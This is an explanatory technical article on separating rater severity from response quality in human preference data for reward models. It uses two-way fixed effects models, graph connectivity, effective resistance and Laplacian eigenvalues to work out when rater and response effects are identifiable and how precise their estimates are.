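# Graph connectivity and the separation of rater bias from response quality in preference data for reward models

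## What is rater bias in preference data, and why try to remove it?

Rater bias is the part of a judgment that comes from the person judging and would change if someone else judged the same thing. It matters in AI development because developers train language models partly on human judgments of the models' responses. They collect these judgments as preference data and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number to a response given its prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters' habits affect the data in a regular way, the reward model can learn that effect as if it were a property of the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that systematic shifts in the labels can bias the learned reward even when every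 rater works independently.

A reward model is usually a language model that has a linear layer in place of the layer that predicts the next word. The linear layer converts the model's internal representation at the end of the response into a single number. What that number measures depends on the training labels.

### Scores and choices

Human labels take two main forms. In the first, a rater gives each response a score. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters in the United States score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, with at least three raters for each response. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 participants talk with language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which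 participants did not see. The rater can also be a language model, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), where the model scores each response separately from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality.

In the second form, the rater chooses between two responses to a prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected such choices for the response pairs of HelpSteer2. Their raters picked one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid.

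Each kind of label has its own training method. With scores, developers use regression: they adjust the reward model to shrink the squared difference between its number and the human score. With choices, the standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

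P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward gap of 1 means the first response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means it wins about 88% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Only the gap appears in this formula, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss.

Developers have reason to consider both Bradley–Terry models and regression on scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system in which a Bradley–Terry model scores each response on its own, and those scores then guide the reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got 93.0 from regression on helpfulness scores and 91.5 from a plain Bradley–Terry model. Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of each preference closed most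 of the gap, and their best result, 94.1, came from a model trained on both kinds of label in turn. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with many different base models and found a large advantage for regression. These results are a good reason to keep collecting scores, even though scores are the labels that a rater's personal standard distorts most.

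### Severity and the two-way model

Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than other raters, whatever the response. Leniency is the opposite tendency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that two AI systems of identical quality can receive different ratings because a harsher rater scored one of them. They expect the problem to be worse in AI work than in large-scale educational testing. Testing companies keep big pools of trained and experienced raters, while AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing platforms or for temporary projects, and in a small pool a few severe raters can shift many labels. Their argument is reasonable, though it is based more on hiring practices than on measurement.

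The simplest statistical description of severity splits every score into three parts:

score = response effect + rater effect + noise

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) uses this model for panels that assess research or grant proposals. The response effect, or quality effect, is the part of a response's score that does not depend on which rater gave it. It may differ from true quality, because if all raters overrate long answers, those answers get a larger response effect. The rater effect is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. Noise is whatever remains, including a rater's inconsistency with themselves, which can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the identical response twice and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The search kept only differences of 15 points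 or more, so the list does not show how common such large differences are.

Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. "Two-way" refers to the two sets of effects, and "fixed" means that each rater and each response has its own free parameter. Assignments are often far from even, so the model's main advantage is that it does not assume severe and lenient raters received equally good responses.

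MacKay and colleagues studied a grant panel in which eleven assessors graded 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal and an average score of about 67. The two-way model estimated assessor effects ranging from −21 to +15. Ranking proposals by the model's estimates instead of plain averages would have changed four of the ten that won funding. Yet a Bayesian comparison of the two methods slightly favoured plain averaging. With only two scores per proposal, the data could not establish whether the assessors really differed that much.

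### A worked example

Suppose a strict rater S has a rater effect of −1 and a lenient rater L has an effect of +1. Response P has quality 4, and responses Q and R both have quality 3. S scores P and R, while L scores R and Q. The example leaves out noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Response | Quality | Score from S | Score from L | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
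| P | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | – | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The raw scores put Q one point above P, although P is the better response. Both raters scored response R, and L gave it 4 while S gave it 2. Since they scored the same response, the difference of 2 must come from the raters. Subtracting 2 from L's scores puts them on S's scale, where Q drops to 2 and P stays at 3, so P is ahead by 1. The corrected scores in the last column also use the convention that the two rater effects add up to zero. Without such a convention, the data determine only the differences between responses and between raters, because raising every response effect by a point and lowering every rater effect by a point leaves all the scores unchanged.

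A drawing of who scored what makes the role of R plain. Each link is a rating, with the score written on it:

```
P ──3── S ──2── R ──4── L ──4── Q
```

The rater–response graph joins a rater to a response whenever that rater scored it. The degree of a rater or response is its number of ratings, so S, R and L have degree 2, while P and Q have degree 1. A connected component is a set of raters and responses joined by chains of ratings, with no link to the rest. Here all five belong to one component, and P can be compared with Q through R, which both raters scored. If L had never scored R, the graph would split into two components, one containing P, S and R and the other containing L and Q. L's score of 4 for Q could then mean a good response and a neutral rater, or a mediocre response and a generous rater, and there would be no way to determine which from these scores alone.

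One popular shortcut, re-centring, ignores the graph and subtracts each rater's average from their scores. S's average is 2.5, so P gets +0.5 and R gets −0.5. L's average is 4, so R and Q both get 0. P then leads Q by 0.5, which is half the true gap. The shortcut treats the two raters' batches as equally good, when S's batch was better by half a point on average. MacKay and colleagues reject re-centring for this reason. If S had seen only excellent responses and L only poor ones, re-centring would have removed the difference between the batches entirely.

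### Three older versions of the problem

Agricultural statisticians met this problem first. A field trial may have more crop varieties than fit on one block of land, and a fertile block raises the yield of everything planted in it, much as a lenient rater raises every score they give. Yates (1936), in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks*, proposed balanced arrangements for such trials and noted that experimenters could also use them to estimate the differences between blocks. MacKay and colleagues trace the additive model to Fisher (1940), in *An Examination of the Different Possible Solutions of a Problem*, and remark that assessment panels seem to use it rarely.

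Much of the theory needed for preference data already exists in economics under other names. Labour economists arrived at the same equation by studying wages. In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999) followed more than a million French workers across over 500,000 employers and split pay into parts due to the person, the firm and observable characteristics, plus a remainder. A worker who changes employer plays the same role for two firms as R does for S and L. Economists have since applied the model to students and teachers, and Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, worked out how the shape of the graph determines the precision of the estimated effects.

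Educational testing is the most closely related field, since its raters are people scoring written or spoken answers. *Least-Squares Models to Correct for Rater Effects in Performance Assessment* (Raymond and Viswesvaran, 1991) fits rater corrections by least squares, with a model nearly identical to the two-way model. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) instead uses what is now called the many-facet Rasch model. In that model, a rater's severity shifts the log-odds of receiving one grade over the grade below, which treats grades as ordered categories with a top and a bottom.

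Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch approach to AI. They reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected, in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on seven-point scales. T5 had the highest raw average among the trained systems. After adjustment for raters, two systems trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people. This reversal is not secure, because the adjustment came from a separate fit for each source, so the same rater could have a different severity in each. They could not estimate a single model covering all the sources, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

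### Where absolute levels matter

When one rater compares two responses side by side, a constant severity lowers both equally and cancels out. A developer who trains only on such choices can largely ignore it. Severity becomes a problem when scores from different raters have to be comparable.

The effect of rater bias is clearest in regression, where the human score is the training target. If a severe rater scores a response one point too low, the target is also one point too low. Averaging several raters reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If raters' severities vary independently, the average of three raters still has about 58% of the spread of a single rater (a factor of 1/√3). HelpSteer2 also kept only the three raters who agreed best on each response, and its vendor removed annotations from raters who consistently disagreed with others. Such filtering probably catches the most extreme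 raters, but it doesn't detect when three raters who agree are all lenient.

Developers often build preference pairs from separate scores, and these pairs can inherit the problem. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a version of the UltraFeedback dataset in which the highest-scoring of four responses is the chosen one and a random other is the rejected one. Wang, Dong and colleagues turned HelpSteer2 into 7,221 pairs by choosing the response with the higher helpfulness score. Neither dataset is badly exposed to differences in rater severity, because a single model judged all of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2's raters scored both responses to a prompt one after the other. The risk is greater when a project assigns each response separately to whichever rater is free. In the worked example, such a project would mark Q as chosen and P as rejected, and Bradley–Terry training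 would then push the two rewards in the wrong direction.

Thresholds fail in the same way, because a developer who keeps only responses that score 4 or more would keep Q and discard P. Training on choices avoids that error but does not provide a usable threshold either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry reward has no absolute meaning, so using it to block unsafe responses or route queries requires a further calibration step.

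The question is hardest when rewards are compared across prompts. Bradley–Terry training on pairs from the same prompt uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the fit unchanged. A reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a reward of 2 on another. Wang, Dong and colleagues consider this a weakness of Bradley–Terry models and say that regression rewards can be compared across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers another solution, which is to have raters compare responses to different prompts, as the theory allows. But the advantage of regression depends on the raters sharing a scale, and Kirk and colleagues concede that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. If one group of raters scored the answers to one prompt and a second group scored the answers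 to another, any difference in the groups' average severity creates the kind of offset between prompts that regression was supposed to remove. Correcting it requires responses that link the groups, but HelpSteer2 had about a thousand raters, and any given raters seldom scored the same set of samples.

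## When can rater and response effects be told apart at all?

The two-way model can compare two groups of raters only if the dataset contains responses that link them. Suppose for now that scores contain no noise. The quality gap between two responses is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the scores. This happens exactly when some chain of ratings joins the two responses. If no chain joins them, every possible gap fits the scores equally well. The thesis *Connectedness and optimality in multidimensional designs* takes this chain definition from Bose (1947).

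### Why a single chain is enough

Suppose two different sets of effects both reproduce the scores. Let x be the change in a response's effect from one set to the other, and y the change in a rater's effect. Each score is the sum of one response effect and one rater effect, so x + y = 0 for every rating. If one response's effect rises by 2, the effect of every rater who scored it must fall by 2, the effect of every other response those raters scored must rise by 2, and so on. Within a connected component, therefore, all response effects shift by the same constant, and all rater effects shift by the same amount in the opposite direction.

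Adding a constant to every rater effect in a connected component and subtracting it from every response effect in that component leaves all the scores unchanged. The constant can differ between components, and no other change to the effects is consistent with the data.

The same fact has a convenient form in linear algebra. The design matrix has a row for each rating and a column for each rater and each response. A row contains a 1 in the column of its rater, a 1 in the column of its response, and zeros elsewhere. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent facts that the scores supply about the unknown effects:

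rank = raters + responses − connected components

MacKay and colleagues derive this count from the least-squares equations, whose null space (the changes in the effects that leave the equations satisfied) has one dimension per component. Jochmans and Weidner show, in an existence theorem for networks in general, that one normalization makes the least-squares estimate unique if the graph is connected. Both results assume that each rater's severity is constant, so they don't cover raters who stretch or compress the scale.

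In the worked example with strict rater S and lenient rater L, the four ratings give four equations. Each letter stands for the effect of that response or rater.

```
P + S = 3
R + S = 2
R + L = 4
Q + L = 4
```

There are five unknowns and one component, so the rank is 4. The missing fact is the overall level, which does not affect the gap between P and Q. Alternately adding and subtracting the scores along the chain cancels both rater effects:

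P − Q = (P + S) − (R + S) + (R + L) − (Q + L) = 3 − 2 + 4 − 4 = 1

Now delete L's rating of R. Three equations remain, the graph splits into two components and the rank falls to 3. All four sets of effects in this table reproduce the three remaining scores:

| S | L | P | R | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
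| +1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

The top row holds the true effects, but every row fits the scores equally well. P leads R by one point in every row because S scored both. The gap between P and Q can take any value, depending on the difference between the rater effects of S and L. Requiring the two rater effects to sum to zero does not fix this gap, since they already do so in every row.

Rater and response effects can remain confounded even with many ratings. Suppose there are two teams of three raters, and each team has its own set of 100 responses, which all three members score. This gives 600 ratings for 206 unknowns, but the rank is only 204, and comparing the teams requires a rank of 205. A single rating by a member of one team on a response from the other would raise the rank to 205 and make the comparison possible.

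A connected graph needs at least raters + responses − 1 ratings, and the worked example has exactly that many. With so few, the model fits any scores perfectly, so the scores can't be used to test it. Each additional rating closes a loop, and its score can be compared with the one the model predicts from the other ratings. If S also scored Q, the model would predict a 2. An actual score of 4 would mean either noise or a rater whose severity changes from one response to another.

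### Normalization, and comparisons that depend on it

A normalization is the convention that fixes the free constant. MacKay and colleagues make the rater effects sum to zero. Jochmans and Weidner first reverse the sign of one set of effects, so that a score becomes a quality minus a severity, and then make the sum of the effects, each weighted by its degree, equal zero. In a connected graph, the choice of normalization shifts the reported levels but does not change any difference between responses.

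When the graph has several components, least squares needs one normalization for each (He and Robin, 2026, *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression*). These normalizations become assumptions when an analyst compares responses across components. Setting the average rater effect to zero in each component assumes that the groups of raters are equally severe. In the split example, this puts Q one point ahead of P. Giving each component the same average response effect instead re-centres the scores and puts P half a point ahead. P is actually one point ahead, but neither analyst could detect the error from the three scores.

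Software can hide the problem. Gaure (2013), in *Multicollinearity, identification, and estimable functions*, warns that lm, the standard regression function in R, does not report the components, which makes its coefficients hard to interpret. Its residuals and its predictions for the observed data are the same as those of a program that handles the components properly, so a good fit is not evidence that a comparison across components is meaningful. Wright, in *Introduction to the 'connected' package*, gives a cattle-breeding example in which two herds share no genotype with two others. lm runs without a warning, and the only sign of the problem is a missing estimate for one herd.

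Ridge regression, which penalizes large effects, removes even that symptom. He and Robin prove that it always has a solution, without any normalization. But in a disconnected graph, the comparison between components comes from the penalty. With a tiny, equal penalty on every effect, ridge regression on the split example puts Q two-thirds of a point ahead of P. If the analyst first subtracts the overall mean of 3 from the scores, Q's lead shrinks to a sixth of a point. The lead therefore doesn't measure quality, because it depends on where the analyst puts zero.

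Comparisons within a component remain valid. The Winsteps manual page *Subset connectedness*, written for the many-facet Rasch program Facets, explains that disconnected data make the output ambiguous, but relative measures within a connected subset keep their meaning. A developer with a split dataset can therefore still turn scores into preference pairs, provided that both responses in each pair belong to the same component.

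### Finding the components

A simple search finds the connected components. It starts with any rater and marks every response they scored. It then marks every other rater who scored one of those responses, then everything those raters scored, and continues until it finds nothing new. The marked raters and responses form one component. If any remain unmarked, the search starts again from one of them. The running time is proportional to the number of ratings, so even millions of scores take little time. Labour economists have long done this routinely. *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data* (Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz, 2002) gives an algorithm that determines which person and firm effects are identifiable.

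The search is worth running even when the rating plan looks well mixed. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes plans in which two raters score each examinee and raters change partners every session. If raters keep the same partners in practice, each pair and its examinees form a separate component. Every examinee still has two scores, so a count of ratings per examinee would not reveal the failure.

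Economists usually keep the largest component and drop the rest. In data on elementary schools in North Carolina, Jochmans and Weidner kept 11,945 of 12,057 teachers, a loss of about 1%. That loss is easy to accept, but dropping small components is riskier for preference data if those components have something in common. For example, if only one team scored the responses in a particular language, the analysis could lose both the team and the language.

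### Responses with a single rating

Responses that only one person scored contribute nothing to the estimates of severity. The effect of such a response appears in one equation only:

response effect = score − rater effect

When only one rater has scored a response, the response effect can adjust to fit that score exactly, whatever severity the analyst assumes for the rater. P and Q in the worked example are such responses. If S had scored a million more responses that nobody else saw, the estimated difference between S and L would be the same, because each response adds one equation and one unknown in the rank formula.

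A response's only rating can still be corrected, as those of P and Q were, once shared responses have established the difference between the raters. But if a rater scored only one response, that rater's own effect absorbs the score, so the rating does not help to estimate the response's quality.

This result applies to the fixed effects model, which does not account for how responses were assigned to raters. If a project assigned responses at random, a low average from one rater would be evidence of severity even if no other rater scored the same responses.

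### The graph of raters alone

Because only shared responses carry information about severity, it is possible to eliminate the response effects and work with raters alone. For any given rater effects, least squares sets each response effect to the average of its scores after subtracting the rater effects. Substitute that average back into the sum of squared errors. For a response that k raters scored, what remains is

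(1/k) × Σ [(sᵢ − sⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)]²

where sᵢ is the score from rater i, bᵢ is that rater's effect, and the sum runs over all pairs of raters who scored the response. Quality has dropped out. The formula compares the gap between two raters' scores on the same response with the gap between their effects. When k is 1 there are no pairs and the sum is empty, which confirms the result for single ratings.

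This leads to a smaller graph, in which two raters are linked once for each response they both scored. Jochmans and Weidner call it the one-mode projection. A response with k different raters contributes k(k − 1)/2 links, so five raters give ten. Each link has weight 1/k because the differences overlap. Among three raters, for example, any two differences determine the third. Fitting the differences with these weights gives exactly the same rater effects as the full model. Jochmans and Weidner point out that unweighted differences give a less efficient estimate.

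The projection links any two raters who rated the same response, so the raters form one component in the smaller graph exactly when they did in the original. It also reduces the computation. For the 15 assessors and 3,000 research outputs that MacKay and colleagues simulated, it cuts the system from 3,015 equations to 15.

The projection also makes it easy to see when extra ratings are redundant for identification. Suppose raters A and B both score 500 responses, and raters C and D both score another 500. The rater graph has just two links, each with a total weight of 250:

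```
A ──250── B        C ──250── D
```

Another 500 shared responses for A and B would double the weight of their link and make the estimated difference between them more precise, but A would still have no connection to C. A single response that B and C both scored would connect all four raters, though the resulting comparison might be very imprecise because it would depend on two noisy scores. Asking the same rater to score the same response again only repeats an existing row of the design matrix and creates no link between raters, although it does help measure how consistent the rater is.

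### Adding a third set of effects

Developers often want to compare the models that wrote the responses as well as the responses themselves. Simply adding an effect for each of these models to the two-way model does not work, because each response comes from one model and the response effects absorb whatever that model contributes. Raising a model's effect by one point and lowering the effects of all its responses by one point leaves every predicted score unchanged. The theorem of Jochmans and Weidner rules out such additions by requiring covariates to vary in a way that rater and response effects cannot reproduce. A response's length also fails this condition, but its position in a rater's queue could meet it, since that position may differ between raters.

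One solution is to replace the response effect with a prompt effect and a model effect:

score = prompt effect + model effect + rater effect + noise

This assumes that no model is unusually good or bad at particular prompts. Under that assumption, raters who never scored the same response may become comparable through shared prompts and models. Testing the factors two at a time (prompts with models, prompts with raters, and models with raters) isn't enough to confirm that they are comparable, and an example with three ratings shows why.

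| Prompt | Model | Rater | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 4 |
| 1 | B | Y | 3 |
| 2 | A | Y | 3 |

Each pair of factors forms a connected graph, but two different explanations fit the scores perfectly. In one, Y is a point stricter than X, and the models and prompts are all equal. In the other, X and Y are equally strict, model B is a point worse than model A, and prompt 2 lowers scores by a point. In the two-way model, moving between two raters on the same response changes only the rater. Here, moving from X to Y also changes the model if the prompt stays the same, and changes the prompt if the model stays the same.

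This is the smallest possible example, and it also fails a simple count. With three factors, two constants are always free, so six effects require a rank of 4, and there are only three ratings. A larger design shows that the problem can survive a sufficient number of ratings. Bérubé (1991), in *Some Properties of Three-Way Layouts*, analyses a four-by-four arrangement that Shah and Khatri published in 1973. With raters as rows, prompts as columns and eight models, it looks like this:

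| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | E | F |
| Rater 2 | C | D | G | H |
| Rater 3 | H | F | A | C |
| Rater 4 | G | E | B | D |

Every rater scores every prompt, each model appears twice, and all three pairs of factors are connected. There are 16 ratings and 16 effects, so full identification requires a rank of 14. Bérubé reports a rank of 13, which is one short. All 16 scores stay the same if the effects of raters 1 and 4 and prompts 2 and 3 rise by one point, while those of models B and E fall by two points and those of models A, D, F and G fall by one. B can still be compared with E, and C with H, but the scores cannot determine whether B is better than C.

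Weeks and Williams gave the classical test for several factors in 1964, in *A Note on the Determination of Connectedness in an N-Way Cross Classification*. As Gaure describes it, each node of the graph is now a rating, and a link joins two ratings that differ in at most one factor. Within a connected component of this graph, all differences between the levels of each factor are identified. For example, if two ratings share a prompt and a model, the difference between their scores is the difference between the raters. Each link in a chain isolates one difference in this way, and the differences can be added along the chain.

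In the three-rating example, any two ratings differ in two factors, so the test finds no links. If Y also scored model A on prompt 1, that rating would differ from each of the original three in exactly one factor, so all four ratings would be connected and every difference would be identified. A score of 3 would mean Y is stricter, and a score of 4 would mean the models and prompts differ.

Passing the Weeks–Williams test is sufficient for separating the effects but not necessary, and the test can greatly overstate how disconnected a design is. Suppose that, instead of Y's extra rating, X scores model B on prompt 2. The score will be 4 if Y is the stricter rater and 2 if the models and prompts differ, so this rating also distinguishes the two explanations. But it differs from each of the original three in two factors, so the test still classes all four ratings as isolated. Wright (2025),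 in *Visualize and Improve Connectedness of Factors in Tables*, uses the test to describe the four-by-four design as completely disconnected into 16 groups, but the design needs only one more piece of information to be fully identified.

The rank of the design matrix gives the exact answer. Bérubé cites a theorem of Eccleston and Russell that all the effects in a three-factor design are identified, apart from the two free constants, if the differences within one factor are identified in the full model and the other two factors form a connected graph. In the four-by-four design, raters and prompts are connected, so it must be the differences between models that are not identified. Gaure knew of no general and intuitive theory for three or more factors. The package that Gaure documents looks for components among the first two factors, assumes that one normalization is enough for each of the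 others, and warns the user if it is not. The order in which the user lists the factors can therefore matter.

Some failures come from how the factors are defined, and more ratings can't fix them. Gaure gives the example of a model with effects for age, year of observation and year of birth, where any two determine the third. A linear trend can then be shifted among the three sets of effects without changing the fit. A developer would create the same problem by giving every rating effects for the calendar week, the week the rater joined and the rater's weeks of experience. If scores drifted steadily downwards, the model could fit the drift as a calendar trend, or as a trend in experience combined with one across joining weeks, however many responses the raters had in common.

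## How does connectivity determine the precision of the estimates?

When scores contain noise, a connected graph guarantees an estimate but not a precise one. In MacKay and colleagues' grant panel, the two-way model's values had a typical uncertainty of 8.4 points, and only the top three proposals could be placed among the ten winners with reasonable confidence.

The variance of an estimate is the noise variance σ² multiplied by a factor that depends only on which raters score which responses. A developer can therefore calculate this factor before collecting any scores. The calculations in this section assume that the noise is independent across scores and has the same variance in each, and that who rates what does not depend on the noise.

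### Ratings as resistors

In the worked example, the estimated gap between responses P and Q came from adding and subtracting four scores along the chain P–S–R–L–Q. The noise in each score is independent, so the variances add up and the estimated gap has variance 4σ². If σ is 1 point, the standard deviation is 2 points, which is twice the true gap. With normally distributed noise, the estimate would put Q ahead of P about 31% of the time. The estimated gap between P and R has a variance of only 2σ², because S scored both responses and the estimate uses just those two scores.

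Most graphs offer many chains between two responses, and least squares combines them all. Electrical circuits give the exact answer. Replace every rating with a resistor of 1 ohm and connect a meter to the two responses. The reading is the effective resistance between them, and Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, prove that

variance of the estimated difference = σ² × effective resistance

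Their theorem covers designs in which every block (here, every rater) has the same number of units. A general variance formula from Jochmans and Weidner gives the same result for any connected graph.

Two rules are enough for small cases. Resistances in a row add up, so a single chain of four ratings has a resistance of 4. For resistances side by side, the reciprocals add up to the reciprocal of the total, so two routes between the same points have less resistance together than either has alone. Suppose S also scores Q. The new rating, with resistance 1, and the old chain from S to Q through R and L, with resistance 3, have a combined resistance of 3/4. Adding the resistance of 1 between P and S gives 1.75, so one extra rating cuts the variance of the gap between P and Q from 4σ² to 1.75σ².

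The resistance between a rater and a response also gives the variance of the score that the model predicts for that pair. In the original example, the model predicts that S would give Q a 2. Three ratings separate S from Q, so this prediction has variance 3σ². If S actually gave Q a 4, that score would add its own noise, so the 2-point discrepancy would have variance 4σ². With σ equal to 1, the standard deviation is 2, so the discrepancy is only one standard deviation and would be no reason to suspect that S is inconsistent.

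Adding a resistor to a circuit never raises the resistance between any two points, so under the model's assumptions an extra rating never makes a comparison less precise. The length of the shortest chain between two nodes is a less reliable guide to precision. Bailey and Cameron give the example of a cube whose corners are nodes, with two extra nodes attached to the same corner. The extra nodes are two links apart, and the resistance between them is 2. Each is four links from the opposite corner of the cube, but the resistance to that corner is only 11/6 because there are many routes across the cube.

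### Two pools and a few bridge responses

A common arrangement has two pools of raters who work on separate material, perhaps in different languages or for different vendors. The only links between them are bridge responses, which raters from both pools score. Suppose there are m bridge responses, each with one rating from pool 1 and two from pool 2.

To find the best precision that this arrangement allows, imagine that each pool has collected unlimited ratings of its own, so that the resistance inside each pool is zero. Extra ratings can only lower the resistance, so the answer is a minimum for any real dataset with these bridges. All the remaining resistance is in the bridges:

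```
            1 rating                      2 ratings
pool 1 ─────── 1 ─────── bridge response ─── 1/2 ─── pool 2
```

The single rating from pool 1 has resistance 1, and the two ratings side by side from pool 2 have resistance 1/2, so each bridge has a resistance of 1.5. The m bridges also lie side by side, which gives a total of 1.5/m. The estimated difference between any rater or ordinary response in pool 1 and any in pool 2 therefore satisfies

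variance ≥ 1.5σ²/m

The standard deviation is at least 0.55σ with 5 bridge responses and at least 0.17σ with 50. No number of further ratings inside the pools would lower either bound.

For a single pair of responses, the bridges may not be the largest source of error. If each response has three ratings, the noise in those ratings adds at least 1/3 + 1/3 to the resistance. With 5 bridges the total is at least 0.97, and the bridges account for less than a third of it. But every comparison between the pools shares the error from the bridges, so averaging over responses does not reduce it. If a developer compares the average quality of 1,000 responses from each pool, the noise of the individual responses nearly vanishes, while the standard deviation from 5 bridges is still at least 0.55σ. An unlucky set of bridge scores shifts all of one pool's responses up or down together, so a quality threshold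 would admit too many responses from one pool and too few from the other.

### The Laplacian and its second eigenvalue

Effective resistance describes one pair at a time. To describe a whole graph, statisticians use its Laplacian, a matrix with a row and a column for every rater and every response. The diagonal holds the degrees. Every other entry is minus the number of ratings that join the two nodes. For the worked example it looks like this:

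```
       P    S    R    L    Q
P      1   −1    0    0    0
S     −1    2   −1    0    0
R      0   −1    2   −1    0
L      0    0   −1    2   −1
Q      0    0    0   −1    1
```

The Laplacian L measures how much a change in the qualities and severities would affect the predicted scores. If each score is modeled as a quality minus a severity, and the vector x holds a change in every quality and severity, then the predicted score for a rating changes by its response's entry in x minus its rater's entry. The product xᵀLx is the sum of the squares of these changes over all ratings. It is zero when x is constant within every connected component, which restates the previous section's identification result. When xᵀLx is small but positive, the scores contain information about the change, but a little noise can hide it.

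Nodes with many ratings would dominate this measure, so it helps to correct for degree. The normalized Laplacian divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of connected components. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ2, is the spectral gap. It is the smallest possible value of

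Σ over ratings (x_response − x_rater)² / Σ over nodes (degree × x²)

among changes x whose degree-weighted sum is zero. The numerator measures how much the predicted scores move and the denominator measures how much the effects move, so λ2 belongs to the change in the effects that is hardest to see. MacKay and colleagues show what this means for uncertainty. After scaling each effect by the square root of its degree, the least precise combination of effects has variance σ²/λ2.

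If λ2 is positive, the graph is connected and every difference is identified. A search for components would show this too, but the size of λ2 also gives information about precision. In the worked example, λ2 = 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29.

A small λ2 indicates a bottleneck. The Cheeger constant C makes this idea exact. Split the nodes into two groups, count the ratings that cross between them, and divide by the total degree of the group with the smaller total. C is the lowest value that any split can achieve. Jochmans and Weidner quote inequalities from Friedland and Nabben (2002) that tie it to λ2:

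2C ≥ λ2 ≥ 1 − √(1 − C²) ≥ C²/2

In the worked example, the best cut is between S and R. One rating crosses it, and P and S have a total degree of 3, so C is 1/3.

C is tiny when few bridges connect two large pools. Suppose each pool has 10,000 ratings, not counting those of 5 bridge responses. Cutting pool 1's five ratings of the bridge responses separates the pools, and pool 1's side has a total degree of 20,005. C is then at most 0.00025, and λ2 is at most 0.0005. If both pools grow tenfold with the same 5 bridges, these limits fall tenfold, but the minimum variance of a comparison across the pools remains 1.5σ²/5. λ2 depends on the width of a bottleneck relative to the size of the groups on either side, so it does not translate directly into the precision of a particular comparison.

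λ2 also depends on the worst bottleneck, even if that bottleneck is unimportant. In a huge, well-mixed project, one rater might score 20 responses that nobody else saw and one that others also scored. That rater and the 20 responses have a total degree of 41, and only one rating connects them to everyone else. C is therefore at most 1/41, so λ2 cannot exceed 0.05, even though comparisons among all the other raters may be very precise.

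Large sparse datasets are likely to contain many such fringes. He and Robin cite a result of Zhang and Rohe (2018) on sparse random graphs in which some nodes attract more links than others. As these graphs grow, they contain more fringes and more very small eigenvalues. A low λ2 is therefore a reason to look for the bottleneck and check which comparisons depend on it.

### A bound on the variance of each effect

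Jochmans and Weidner combine λ2 with the degrees to bound the variance of every single effect. In a connected graph with independent noise of equal variance,

σ²/dᵢ − 2σ²/M ≤ var(α̂ᵢ) ≤ (σ²/dᵢ) × (1 + 1/(λ2 hᵢ)) − 2σ²/M

Here α̂ᵢ is the least-squares estimate for node i, which is a quality if i is a response and a severity if i is a rater. The paper's degree-weighted normalization sets its zero point. The node's degree is dᵢ, the harmonic mean of its neighbours' degrees is hᵢ, and the sum of all degrees is M, which is twice the number of ratings. The printed theorem has the number of links in place of M, but the proof requires M, and the printed version fails for a graph in which one rater scores everything. In a large dataset, the term containing M is negligible either way.

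The main term, σ²/dᵢ, is the variance of an average of dᵢ scores. A response's estimate would have this variance if every rater's severity were already known. Better connections elsewhere in the graph can reduce the variance below this by at most the last term, which is negligible. The estimate for a response with three ratings therefore always has a standard deviation of about 0.58σ or more.

The factor in brackets limits how much unknown severities can increase the variance, and it depends on the product of λ2 and hᵢ. A response's neighbours are its raters, so hᵢ is large when those raters have scored many other responses. Suppose a response has three raters with 100 ratings each, so that hᵢ is 100. The variance is then at most 1.1 times σ²/3 if λ2 is 0.1, 2 times if λ2 is 0.01, and 11 times if λ2 is 0.001. Because hᵢ is a harmonic mean, it is sensitive to small values, and would drop from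 100 to about 6 if one of the three raters had made only 2 ratings.

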